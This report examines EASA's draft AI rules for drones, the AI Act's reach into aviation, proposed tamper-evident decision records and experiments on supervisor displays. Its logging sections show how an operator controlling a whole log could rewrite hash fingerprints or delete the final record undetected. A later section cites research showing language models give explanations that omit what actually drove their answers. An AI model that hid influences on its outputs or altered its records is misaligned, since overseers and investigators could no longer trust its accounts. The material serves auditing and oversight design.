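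EASA also wants authorities to ask what happens after approval. Its questions cover falling performance, cyber attacks, misuse, unexpected behaviour and "data drift", where the data a system receives gradually diverge from the data used to develop it. For example, a camera function trained mostly on summer images might perform worse over snow. The operator would have to compare its performance across seasons to notice this.

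The same paper covers AI tools that companies use on the ground. Such a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks all its output. If people rely on the output for safety without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that fits the risk. For example, an operator might use AI to search a year of flight logs and choose 20 diversions for an inspector to review. Unless someone also examined the rest, the operator would need evidence to support the tool's selection.

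### Evidence that the training covers the conditions

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the process of showing that a learned function is fit for use. The evidence comes largely from the data used to train the function and from tests on new cases. The essay describes a W-shaped process in which one V covers the data and training, and a second covers the working version installed in the aircraft.

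The operational design domain, meaning the conditions that the manufacturer declared and tested, is central to this evidence. An inspector may be unable to trace a turn to a particular rule, but can check whether it happened within those conditions. For this check, the drone would have to store the conditions at the time, such as light and rain, along with the decision.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), objectives DM-08 and LM-16 in Issue 02 concern coverage of the operational design domain. Applicants have to show that their data are representative and that their tests leave no safety gaps within that domain. One suggested method divides the operating conditions into many small boxes, called hypercubes, and checks whether each has enough data and whether the model behaves stably there.

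The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of variables. If engineers describe the helicopter detector's conditions with five variables (distance, light, rain, background and viewing angle) and split each into ten bands, they get 100,000 boxes. Ten variables would give ten billion, more than any test programme could cover. Engineers would have to show that some combinations cannot occur, or that results in one box support conclusions about its neighbours.

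*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into evidence about the machine-learned part. For example, "flights over suburbs in daylight" might be a reasonable limit for an operator, but an engineer still has to decide how low the sun may be, how many trees may hide a helicopter, and what the camera should do at dusk.

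Even good coverage does not prove that a particular decision was right. The detector could mistake a bird for a helicopter at noon in clear weather, well within its declared conditions.

### The draft specifications in NPA 2025-07

The November 2025 proposal would turn much of this discussion into numbered specifications, which EASA presents as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at rules for AI across all aviation sectors.

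*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone website 120mAGL, summarises four of them:

- **DS.AI.010** sets the scope, which is AI at Levels 1 and 2.
- **DS.AI.040** requires organisations to define how they will comply and to document it, including their risk assessments and human oversight.
- **DS.AI.130** covers risk assessment. Hazards run from H1, for deaths, to H5, for no impact, and the level of assurance depends on the risk.
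- **DS.AI.170** covers human-centred design, including operational explainability, a shared picture of the situation, the division of tasks and the handling of errors.

The exclusions in DS.AI.010 may matter as much to drone companies as the requirements. According to the article, the proposal leaves out systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The classification depends on the drone's other safeguards as well as on the AI. A drone that hits a helicopter could kill everyone aboard, so a learned camera function that was the only protection against a collision might fall outside the proposal. If a separate ADS-B receiver could also trigger the avoidance turn, a failure of the camera function alone might be less serious.

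The proposal also excludes systems that keep learning in service. This simplifies investigations, because a version number can then identify the exact model a drone was running. If each drone in a fleet learned from its own flights, two aircraft with the same approved software could soon behave differently in the same situation.

DS.AI.130 gives "extremely improbable" as less than once in a billion operating hours. A fleet flying 100,000 hours a year would need 10,000 years to fly that long, so a clean flight log can prove little about whether a system meets this standard. For the rarest and worst failures, a certification body has to rely on tests, analysis and independent safeguards as well as experience.

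Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reported that aviation companies were considering whether the cost of complying with the proposal could slow development or weaken their competitive position. A small drone manufacturer might struggle to pay for the tests and documents. However, because the proposal ties assurance to risk, a company should be able to spend less on assuring an AI function that suggests delivery times than on one that avoids other aircraft.

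### How the AI Act reaches drones

Three articles of the AI Act are closely relevant to an oversight interface. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article covers the overseers' ability to understand a system's limits, resist automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely.

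Articles 12, 13 and 14 do not apply directly to the delivery drone as an aviation product. The Act lists aviation, including unmanned aircraft, in Section B of Annex I, which covers products that remain under their own safety laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in those products.

Article 108 of the *EU AI Act* applies the Act to aviation indirectly, by amending the EU's main aviation regulation, 2018/1139. When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules about AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 to 14, "shall be taken into account". The duty therefore falls on the Commission, which may adapt the requirements to aviation. Manufacturers and operators get a new duty only when an aviation rule imposes one.

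At present, an inspector who found that the delivery drone kept no log of its decisions would need an existing aviation rule or a condition in the operator's authorisation, and could not simply cite Article 12 against the operator.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, kept this arrangement and extended it. It adds the same paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, so the Commission must consider the AI requirements in more of its rule-making (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The official explanation, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls this a "technical correction" and says that the duty does not interfere with the role of existing aviation authorities. EASA and national authorities therefore remain responsible for checking drones.

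The European Union regulation informally called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also changed the definition of a safety component. This affects Article 108, which covers only AI that is a safety component. AI used solely for convenience or efficiency does not count, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A program that only puts deliveries in a faster order would probably not count. The landing-site selector should count, even if a manufacturer describes it as a convenience, because a bad choice could bring the drone down on a playground.

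The new Article 60a also lets EU countries permit tests of high-risk AI in real conditions for products in Section B. The company and the relevant authority must agree a test plan, and the tests must follow aviation law. The tests check whether the system meets Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. A drone company could therefore gather evidence on whether its logs and human controls meet Articles 12 and 14 before any drone regulation includes those requirements.

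The timetable for aviation remains open. The Act's rules for high-risk AI in products now start on 2 August 2028, delayed, according to the recitals, because standards and national authorities' preparations were late. The Commission's duty under Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. Under the recitals, new AI requirements for machinery should apply by August 2028. The recital on aviation gives no such date, so the drone rules could take longer.

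### Flights that nobody watches continuously

Issue 02 and NPA 2025-07 stop at Level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened for comment Proposed Issue 03, which extends the discussion to Level 3, where the person using the system may be "remotely present, or not present". Many plans for large drone fleets depend on moving to Level 3, because a company saves little if each aircraft needs its own full-time supervisor.

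*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight for these flights. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system sends an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring that a human would otherwise do. According to the essay, EASA intends both to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

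If the delivery drone never detects the helicopter, it sends no alert, and the remote supervisor has no reason to look. The drone therefore also needs to send an alert when its detection may be unreliable, such as when a camera is blocked or the traffic feed is lost.

Delegated oversight could do better on this point. On the delivery drone, the oversight system might have its own receiver and check during every diversion that the distance to other aircraft is increasing, that the battery will last and that the landing site is on the operator's list. If a check failed, it could order a simpler manoeuvre that the operator had planned before take-off. It could respond in a fraction of a second, and its checks would not become less reliable after a hundred safe diversions.

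The oversight system would have to be independent of the system it oversees. If both used the same ADS-B feed, one wrong position could mislead both. They could also share a mistaken assumption, such as that a new playground is still an empty field, because both use an outdated map. An authority would need evidence about the faults the two systems might share, as well as about how often the oversight system worked in tests.

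Issue 03 also proposes a change that could reduce the evidence required. According to the essay, EASA would let AI with a proven "net safety benefit" meet an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures. An EASA board would decide each case. A drone that replaced crewed helicopters on power-line inspections might qualify because it would keep crews out of danger, but the company would also have to count the new risks to people on the ground.

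EASA would also accept data gathered in "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights. For example, a new helicopter detector could run alongside the approved one without controlling the drone. Engineers could then examine each case where the two disagreed, although this would not reveal a helicopter that both had missed.

### Whether a machine can provide human oversight

The wording of Article 14 is a serious obstacle to EASA's idea, because it calls for effective oversight by natural persons and the oversight system is not a person. Regulation 2026/1744 did not amend Article 14. The Act lets manufacturers build oversight measures into their systems, but these measures are meant to help people oversee the AI.

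EASA's best argument is that Article 14 requires oversight while a system is "in use", which for a drone's AI may mean years. People could oversee it throughout that time without watching each flight, by writing the limits that the oversight system enforces, reviewing that system's interventions and grounding the fleet if they found a pattern of errors.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an air traffic control example of how this could work. Experienced controllers keep testing the AI, compare notes across sectors to find common errors, and decide where to use it. Engineers then look for the causes. The framework describes these people separately from oversight technology such as dashboards, warning systems and audit logs. At the delivery company, a similar team might notice that drones in one district keep diverting for birds, and the team might then switch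 off the camera function there.

That would be human oversight of the fleet, but not of the flight on which the drone met the helicopter, because nobody could have changed the outcome in time. Article 14 also covers a person's ability to intervene in the system or stop it, which is hard to reconcile with a flight that no human takes part in. If the oversight system alerted someone on duty who could still act, Article 14 would be easier to satisfy, but the arrangement would then include remote oversight.

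Delegated oversight should therefore not count as human oversight of an individual flight. The Commission could still permit it for drones, because Article 108 only requires the Commission to take Article 14 into account. It could decide that an independent machine, backed by people who review the fleet, makes some flights safe enough. Saying so openly would be clearer than calling the machine human oversight, since the public would reasonably take that phrase to mean that a person was watching.

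The comment period on Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026. EASA's conference paper the following month suggested that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it did not report what respondents thought of delegated oversight. EU drone rules already require the operator of an autonomous flight to allocate the pilot's responsibilities among its people, so a company could not assign those responsibilities to the oversight system.

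Those people would depend heavily on records, since none of them would have seen the flight. An investigator would need to know what the flight software and the oversight system each detected, whether they disagreed, and which was controlling the drone when it turned.

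## Proposed designs for recording and explaining a drone's decisions

Most designs for recording automated decisions come from outside aviation. Researchers who build software agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by using other programs) face much the same problem as drone investigators. When a chain of automated steps goes wrong, someone has to work out what happened and who authorised it. Robotics researchers have applied similar ideas to machines that move, but few have worked with drones.

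### From software log to audit record

A software log is a running list of messages that programmers choose to save, mostly to help them find faults. The delivery drone's log might contain "traffic alert" and, a few seconds later, "new dest B". The programmer who wrote the code would understand these messages, but an inspector might not. The programmer may also never have logged the landing sites that the drone rejected.

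*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that every decision should produce an audit record with the same fields. The record should be tamper-evident, meaning that a later change leaves a detectable trace, and should remain useful when other records are missing. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an untested conceptual proposal, adds rules on how long to keep a record, who may read it and who is accountable for it.

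A fixed format helps most when someone has to search the records. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compared searches of structured records with text searches. When they looked for actions that a safety rule had checked, about 13 in every 1,000 text results were relevant, while every result from the structured search was. An inspector searching a year of drone logs for the word "cancel" would have similar trouble picking out all the diversions that supervisors had cancelled.

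A complete record is harder to achieve. Tallam's design sends every action through a single decision point, which records it. On a drone, some actions might bypass that point. For example, an older battery protection function could start a landing without going through the main software. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise a complete record, since their recorder can protect only the events that reach it. Gaps in the numbering reveal removed records, but not events that never reached the recorder.

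Records can also disappear by accident. Suppose the delivery drone had crashed and burned during the diversion, leaving the control station with only records 1 to 40 and record 43. Tallam wants each record to make sense by itself and to identify related records, so the investigator would know that others were missing. This prevents the serious mistake of treating a missing record of a supervisor's command as proof that the supervisor gave none.

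The surviving records can also narrow down what the drone might have done. If record 40 lists three permitted landing sites, the drone was probably heading for one of them. Tallam tested this kind of reconstruction on 1,000 synthetic workflows. When some records were missing, it never ruled out an action that had happened.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint depends on the record's contents and on the previous record's fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it impractical to find two files with the same fingerprint.

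A much weaker function is enough to show the principle. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the number in the new record, and keep the last two digits:

| Record | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Helicopter first detected at 840 metres | 0 × 3 + 840 = 840 | 40 |
| 2. Drone starts to turn at 610 metres | 40 × 3 + 610 = 730 | 30 |
| 3. Closest distance is 455 metres | 30 × 3 + 455 = 545 | 45 |

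Suppose someone later changes 610 to 790, so that the drone seems to have reacted sooner. The second fingerprint becomes 10 and the third becomes 85. An inspector who already holds the original final fingerprint, 45, can tell that someone has changed the file.

Without that outside copy, a person who controls the whole file could replace the old fingerprints with 10 and 85. The last record is especially vulnerable because no later record depends on it. In each of 2,000 trials, Tallam deleted one record at random from a chain. The chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions and missed those at the end. When Tallam added a separate signed copy of the latest fingerprint, the system caught every deletion. Random deletion is an easy test, though, because someone trying to hide a bad landing would target the last record.

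Bindschaedler and colleagues group the records into batches and publish one 32-byte fingerprint for each batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In tests on synthetic tasks and on records from a program that repairs software, their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

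These costs would not be an obstacle for a drone, but its radio link might be. A drone that makes ten records a second and sends a fingerprint after every 100 always has up to ten seconds of records with no outside protection. In a crash, those seconds are likely to matter most. The drone could send fingerprints more often, but that would not help if the link had already failed.

A hash chain also cannot show that a record was true when the drone made it. If the camera function mistakes a bird for a helicopter, the chain will preserve the mistake. An attacker who takes control of the drone can also add false records from then on. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and claim to protect only the records made before the attack. An investigator would still have to check the file against outside evidence, such as the helicopter's data.

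### A full record of the diversion

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder in which each record has eight fields, covering the proposed action, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the command sent, its effects, the information used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, a robot design that also saves the rejected alternatives and the conditions under which the robot would have acted differently. Sharma and Shah propose recording what a person saw before making a decision.

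Together, these proposals could produce the following record for the delivery drone:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:12.6, from the satellite clock |
| Sensor evidence | Helicopter's ADS-B messages since 14:03:05; camera images 5512 and 5513; battery reading |
| Confidence | 0.91 from the camera function that the object is a helicopter |
| Constraint applied | Stay at least 300 metres away; predicted distance on the planned route is 120 metres |
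| Options rejected | Continue or hover (too close); site A (route crosses the helicopter's path); site C (people in the car park) |
| Software version | Avoidance software 4.2; camera model 17; operator's settings of 3 March |
| Action | Turn right towards site B |
| Outcome | Closest distance 455 metres; landed at site B at 14:05:10 with the parcel |
| What the supervisor saw | Alert, map and chosen site from 14:03:13.4; four other drones on the screen |
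| What the supervisor did | Opened the drone's map at 14:03:21; gave no command |

A drone cannot record the outcome of a decision when it makes the decision. In Tallam's design nobody can edit a sealed record, so the outcome would go into a later record that refers to the first. A correction would also go into a later record, so an inspector could see both the original entry and the change.

A confidence score of 0.91 means a 91% chance that the object is a helicopter only if the manufacturer has checked the scores against real results. Even then, about nine in every 100 objects with that score would be something else.

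A version number can also be wrong if an engineer changes the program and forgets to update the number. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this problem by storing a hash of the program itself.

The supervisor's entries show that the alert appeared at 14:03:13.4 and that the supervisor opened the map almost eight seconds later, but not when the supervisor noticed the alert. The supervisor could have been dealing with another drone in that time, but an investigator might blame the delay on inattention. The record should therefore include alerts from the other four drones during those seconds.

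### Evidence traceability

Temel proposes a way to measure how well a record supports a decision:

**Evidence traceability = factors linked to logged sensor evidence ÷ all factors in the decision**

Suppose the choice of site B depended on five factors:

- the helicopter's position, linked to its ADS-B messages
- the predicted distance, linked to the tracks of both aircraft
- the people at site C, linked to a camera image
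- the drone's remaining range, linked to the battery reading
- the clear ground at site B, with a broken link to the camera image

Four of the five factors have a complete link, so the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Temel also gives partial credit. If the record preserves two of the three steps between the camera image and the finding that site B was clear, the fifth factor counts as two thirds. The partial score is then 4⅔ ÷ 5, or about 93%.

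Neither score reflects the importance of the missing link. If the drone had hit someone at site B, the investigator would want that image more than anything else in the record. A manufacturer could also raise the score to four out of four by leaving the fifth factor off the list. An authority using this measure would therefore have to agree the list of factors with the manufacturer before the flights began.

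Temel tested TRACE on a simulated warehouse robot over 500 decisions and reported an average traceability of 98.6%. The result depends heavily on the failure rates Temel chose for the simulation, such as a 3% chance that each link to evidence would be corrupted. Temel also compared TRACE with other explanation methods, but estimated their scores without running them.

TRACE also has a stricter measure, decision reconstructability, which requires the record to contain the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. The paper gives this as 98.1%, but it also counts 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would make it 95.4%. Both figures suggest that a robot can save such records as it works, but they do not predict how many would survive on a drone with vibration, a weak radio link and a damaged camera.

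### When a person can step in

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, place a separate layer of software between a robot's planning program and its hardware. This layer checks each proposed action against a set of rules, monitors the action and involves a person when necessary. It supports five modes of human authority, which might work as follows on the delivery drone:

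- **Approval-required:** The drone waits for the supervisor to approve the diversion.
- **Approval-on-escalation:** The drone diverts by itself but asks for approval in high-risk cases, such as when every landing site has people nearby.
- **Interrupt-enabled:** The supervisor can pause or stop the diversion at any time.
- **Takeover-enabled:** The supervisor can take direct control.
- **Review-only:** A person examines the decision after the flight.

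The decision record should include the mode, because the mode changes the meaning of "gave no command". In approval-required mode, a drone that received no answer would still be waiting near the helicopter. In interrupt-enabled mode, it would have continued to site B, and the supervisor's silence could mean either agreement or inattention. Sharma and Shah want designers to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers. For example, the system might ask another person or switch to a safe fallback.

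Qin and colleagues tested their system on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started, but missed 38.7% of the violations that arose during an action. It detected a person who came too close only 24.8% of the time, largely because it looked for this in only some of the simulated settings. The violations missed during an action are more worrying for drones, because a diversion may be safe when it starts and become dangerous when the helicopter changes course.

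*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a system that helps a group of drones search for a missing person. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, interprets clues such as a hat in a lake. A separate probability model then ranks five search strategies.

The drones must stay within a fixed safety envelope, whatever the language model recommends. The envelope sets a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from home, no-fly areas and a battery reserve. On the delivery drone, a similar envelope could block a landing on a playground even if the landing-site selector had chosen that site.

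Fixed limits can conflict, however. The only safe path away from the helicopter might cross a forbidden area, and a minimum altitude cannot apply to a drone that has to land. The operator would have to rank the limits before the flight, and the decision record should show which one took priority.

CAIRN refers some decisions to a person. One test for when to do so uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the five strategies. In one example, searching around the missing person's last known position has a probability of 65%. The entropy is 1.61 bits, and a drone needs approval to switch from this strategy to a less likely one. In another, four strategies have probabilities between 21% and 23%. The entropy is 2.29 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five options, and a drone may switch among those four as long as it notifies a person.

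When the system is less certain because four search plans look almost equally good, the drone can be given more freedom, since changing from one plan to another is unlikely to do much harm. The same rule would be dangerous near a helicopter, where uncertainty about the helicopter's position calls for a wider turn or an immediate request for help.

CAIRN also defers to a person when a task would use too many resources for its likely benefit, or when the recommendations of its automated advisers on safety, ethics and regulation cannot be reconciled. Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with seven descriptions of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. They left out collision avoidance to speed up the simulation. Each stage that used the language model took 30 to 45 seconds. In the delivery example, the helicopter and the drone close at about 30 metres a second,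 so the drone has only about 20 seconds to act when they are 610 metres apart. A system like CAIRN could reasonably help choose where to search, but it would be far too slow to choose the drone's turn in the delivery example.

### When a drone must explain itself

A drone that explained every small correction would bury the important messages. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, wrote 17 questions to help designers find out what the people working with drones need. Four of them deal with explanations. For the delivery drone, the answers might be:

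- **In what situations would people need an explanation?** When the drone leaves its route or abandons a delivery.
- **Why would they need it?** To tell a sensible diversion from a fault.
- **What should it include?** The helicopter, the chosen landing site and the time until landing.
- **When might they override the drone after reading it, and how?** If they know that site B is in use, they might choose another site.

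The last question is especially useful because an explanation that could never change what the supervisor does probably belongs in the decision record, not on the screen during the flight.

Agrawal and colleagues applied their questions to a firefighting system, using notes from earlier meetings with firefighters. They had not yet tried the questions in live interviews or built the resulting design into a drone. The tests of TRACE, CAIRN and the simulated robot arm did not measure whether supervisors caught more bad decisions, which would require experiments with people.

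Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, recommend views that let a person see why a machine made an earlier decision. A supervisor who had been busy with another drone could then find out why a drone had diverted without searching through old alerts.

The standard IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineering organisation IEEE, grades transparency separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other experts in disputes. Each group's scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The levels for users are roughly:

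1. The user has a manual that explains how the system behaves in typical situations.
2. The user also has interactive training.
3. The user can ask for a short explanation of what the system has just done.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a particular situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

At Level 3, the supervisor could press a button during the diversion and learn that the drone had turned because of a helicopter. At Level 4, the supervisor could ask before take-off what the drone would do if a helicopter left the hospital. Asking in advance could be more valuable because the supervisor would have time to find a bad landing site and remove it from the list.

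A system can have a high level for one group and a low level for another. The delivery drone could answer its supervisor's questions but explain nothing to someone who watched it land in the park. The levels also describe the kinds of explanation a system provides, not their accuracy, so a system with a high level can still give an incorrect explanation.

### Whether an explanation gives the real cause

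Critics of automated explanations point out that software can give a convincing reason for a decision that had little to do with how it made that decision. A decision record containing such an explanation could mislead an investigator who relied on it.

The cause of a drone's decision is fairly easy to establish when the drone follows a fixed rule, such as turning whenever the predicted distance falls below 300 metres. An investigator can confirm the cause by running the same version of the rule with the saved inputs.

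The learned camera function is harder to explain. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result, which here might include the helicopter's rotor. Temel cites earlier research showing that one measure of influence, the "attention" within a neural network, often fails to reflect what caused the result. TRACE can link a detection to the sensor data behind it, but this does not explain why the learned function classified those data as it did.

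Language models pose the greatest difficulty because they can write a fluent explanation for almost anything. When Cleland-Huang and colleagues asked one whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red bike, it answered yes in one run and no in another, with a plausible reason each time.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. They arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

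Bindschaedler and colleagues record the proposed action, the information behind it and the result, but not the model's reasoning. They argue that reasoning text varies between models and versions, and may contain private or commercially sensitive material. Omitting the reasoning avoids preserving a false explanation as if it were evidence, but the investigator must find the cause another way.

Temel's records include conditions that would have changed the decision, so engineers can test the stated reason. The delivery drone's record might state that the drone would have continued if the predicted distance had been more than 300 metres. An engineer could load the saved inputs, change the distance to 310 metres and run the software again. If the drone still turned, the stated reason would be wrong or incomplete.

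This test is much stronger evidence than a written explanation, but the engineer needs the exact software and complete inputs to run it. A program that involves chance may also give a different answer on each run. Changing one input at a time can miss a cause that depends on two inputs together. For example, the camera function might mistake birds for helicopters only when the sun is low and the lens is wet.

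Generated explanations can still give a supervisor a quick summary or an investigator a place to start. The record should label them as generated and store them separately from the sensor data, rule results and commands. An investigator should not treat an explanation as proof of the cause unless a rerun supports it.

### Privacy, trade secrets, bandwidth and storage

A full decision record could contain pictures of people in their gardens, and would contain a detailed account of the supervisor's work. Cleland-Huang and colleagues' 2022 paper mentions eye-trackers as one way to collect data about people who work with a machine. Eye-tracking could help establish whether the supervisor looked at an alert, but many employees would reasonably object to it. A record of what was on the screen and which controls the supervisor used would answer most of the same questions less intrusively.

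Bindschaedler and colleagues protect private material by encrypting it and storing it outside the hash chain, which holds fingerprints and basic details such as the time. An operator could therefore delete a camera image at the end of its retention period without breaking the chain. The remaining fingerprint would prove that the record had existed, but not what the image had shown.

The same design can protect trade secrets. Each record has its own key, so an operator could let an inspector read three records out of 1,000 and keep the rest closed. Each batch also has a key, and anyone who obtained it, perhaps through a court order, could read every record in that batch.

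Bandwidth limits how much a drone can send during a flight. Temel estimates that TRACE would produce 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision. At ten decisions a second, that is up to 0.4 megabits a second for each drone, not counting video. A weak mobile connection might not be able to carry this. The drone could store the full record on board and send a short summary with each fingerprint, so investigators would still have the summaries if the drone sank in a river.

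A small fleet would need little storage. Temel estimates that each robot would produce 70 to 175 megabytes an hour. At that rate, 100 drones each flying five hours a day would produce about 1 to 2.6 terabytes a month, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. For 100,000 robots working around the clock, however, Temel calculates that six months of records would take more than 30 petabytes (30,000 terabytes). Compression might reduce this to between 2 and 5 petabytes, but Temel has not tested that projection at scale.

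To save space, Temel would keep full details for 24 hours and then keep complete records only for decisions that the system had flagged. This could delete records that are needed later. For example, the system would raise no flag for a helicopter it failed to detect, and the full record would be gone if the helicopter's pilot complained two days later. Small operators, at least, could afford to keep every full record for several weeks and use summaries only for older flights.

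### Letting outsiders check the records

An operator has much control over an audit if it keeps its own records, chooses which of them to show and holds the keys. If an outside party keeps a copy of the records' cryptographic fingerprints, the operator cannot alter the records unnoticed, but the operator and the auditor must both trust that party.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite to be enough for a company's internal audits. Where the parties have agreed on an auditor, they say a shared public log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain. They reserve blockchains for parties that have not agreed on anyone to trust.

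An existing civil aviation authority or accident investigation body could fill this role by receiving the fingerprints directly from drones and traffic services. In a dispute over a late traffic warning, the operator and the traffic service would each have to produce records that matched the fingerprints already submitted. A public blockchain would add little within one country, but it might help when the companies and authorities are in several countries.

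Even with the fingerprints, the records could become unreadable if an operator lost the keys or deleted the contents, so the authority would also need to require the operator to preserve both.

Inspectors should choose the records themselves. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the number, time and type of each event can remain readable while the contents stay encrypted. An inspector could use these details to pick 20 diversions at random and some flights on which the drone reported no traffic. The operator would then decrypt those records for comparison with radar data.

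## Experiments on what supervisors need to be shown

An inspector can use a tamper-evident log after the flight, but the supervisor has to judge the diversion from a screen while the drone is still turning. EASA wants that screen to show the right details at the right moment, and experiments can help identify those details. Researchers give people different versions of a display, make the automation's advice wrong some of the time, and count how often people accept good advice and reject bad.

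Both counts matter on the delivery flight, because a supervisor who accepts a bad landing site may let the drone land among children, and one who cancels a good diversion may send it back towards the helicopter.

Defence research organisations ran or advised on much of this work. In most of the tasks, people choose an unmanned vehicle to send or a route to take. These decisions are close enough to choosing a landing site for the results to be useful here.

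### What the drone is doing, why, and what comes next

Many of the experiments use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. "Transparency" here means how much a display shows people about the software's behaviour. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, traces the model to Endsley's older theory of situation awareness. In that theory, a person first perceives what is nearby, then understands what it means, and then predicts what will happen next.

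The model sorts the information on a display into three levels. For the delivery drone, they might be:

- **Level 1, what the system is doing:** "Diverting to site B."
- **Level 2, why:** "Helicopter ahead. Site A is across its path. People at site C."
- **Level 3, what it expects, and how sure it is:** "Landing in 90 seconds with 20% battery. Helicopter may turn left."

Chen and colleagues suggested that someone short of time might need only Levels 1 and 3. That would suit the diversion, because the supervisor could act on a landing site and a time without reading about the sites the drone rejected. But if the drone had mistaken a row of bins at site C for people, only the Level 2 message would give the supervisor a chance to notice. Nobody had tested the suggestion when Bhaskara reviewed the research in 2017.

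### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as a new intelligence report. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the reasons for the recommendation, and the third also showed uncertainties, with messages such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

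Bhaskara gives the results for the second and third versions and the improvement over the first, from which the first row below follows:

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

People followed 45% of the bad recommendations when shown the basic plan and 19% when shown all the information. The reasons helped people with both good and bad advice, while the uncertainty messages helped mainly with bad advice. Response time and workload did not rise with the added information.

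Other early experiments gave less support for showing people more information. Bhaskara describes one by Wright and colleagues, in which people guided a convoy and the software sometimes recommended a new route. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when they were given a reason, such as dense fog, but the number rose again when they were also shown how old the fog report was. A report's age is useful only to someone who knows how quickly fog clears, so people may have been unsure what to do with it.

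Only one of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, by Selkowitz and colleagues, measured situation awareness directly. They paused a simulation and asked people what a robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. People gave the best answers about reasons and outcomes when the display included predictions. Showing how uncertain the predictions were did not improve the answers further.

People's opinions of a display are also a poor guide to how well they perform with it. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a separate evaluation of a similar interface, reports that showing uncertainty improved performance but seemed to make the system less usable. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose as the displays showed more, then stopped rising once they showed uncertainty. That may be a good result, because a supervisor who reads that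 the software is unsure has no reason to trust it more. A manufacturer that chose its display by asking supervisors which they liked could easily discard the uncertainty message that helped people catch bad plans.

### More good advice accepted, but no more bad advice caught

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run larger experiments with a similar task. A participant sees two unmanned vehicles on a map and chooses the better one for a mission based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. These factors have different weights, and rain or traffic on a vehicle's path changes its scores. An automated "Recommender" suggests one vehicle. The low-transparency display shows how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The high-transparency display adds bar graphs showing how the Recommender calculated each score, so a participant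 can see whether it failed to account for rain.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested 73 students on 150 missions each, with advice that was right 80% of the time. The students accepted 88% of the good advice with the low-transparency display and 92% with the high-transparency one. The difference was 0.43 times the typical spread in the data (Cohen's *d*); researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The students did not reject significantly more of the bad advice with the high-transparency display.

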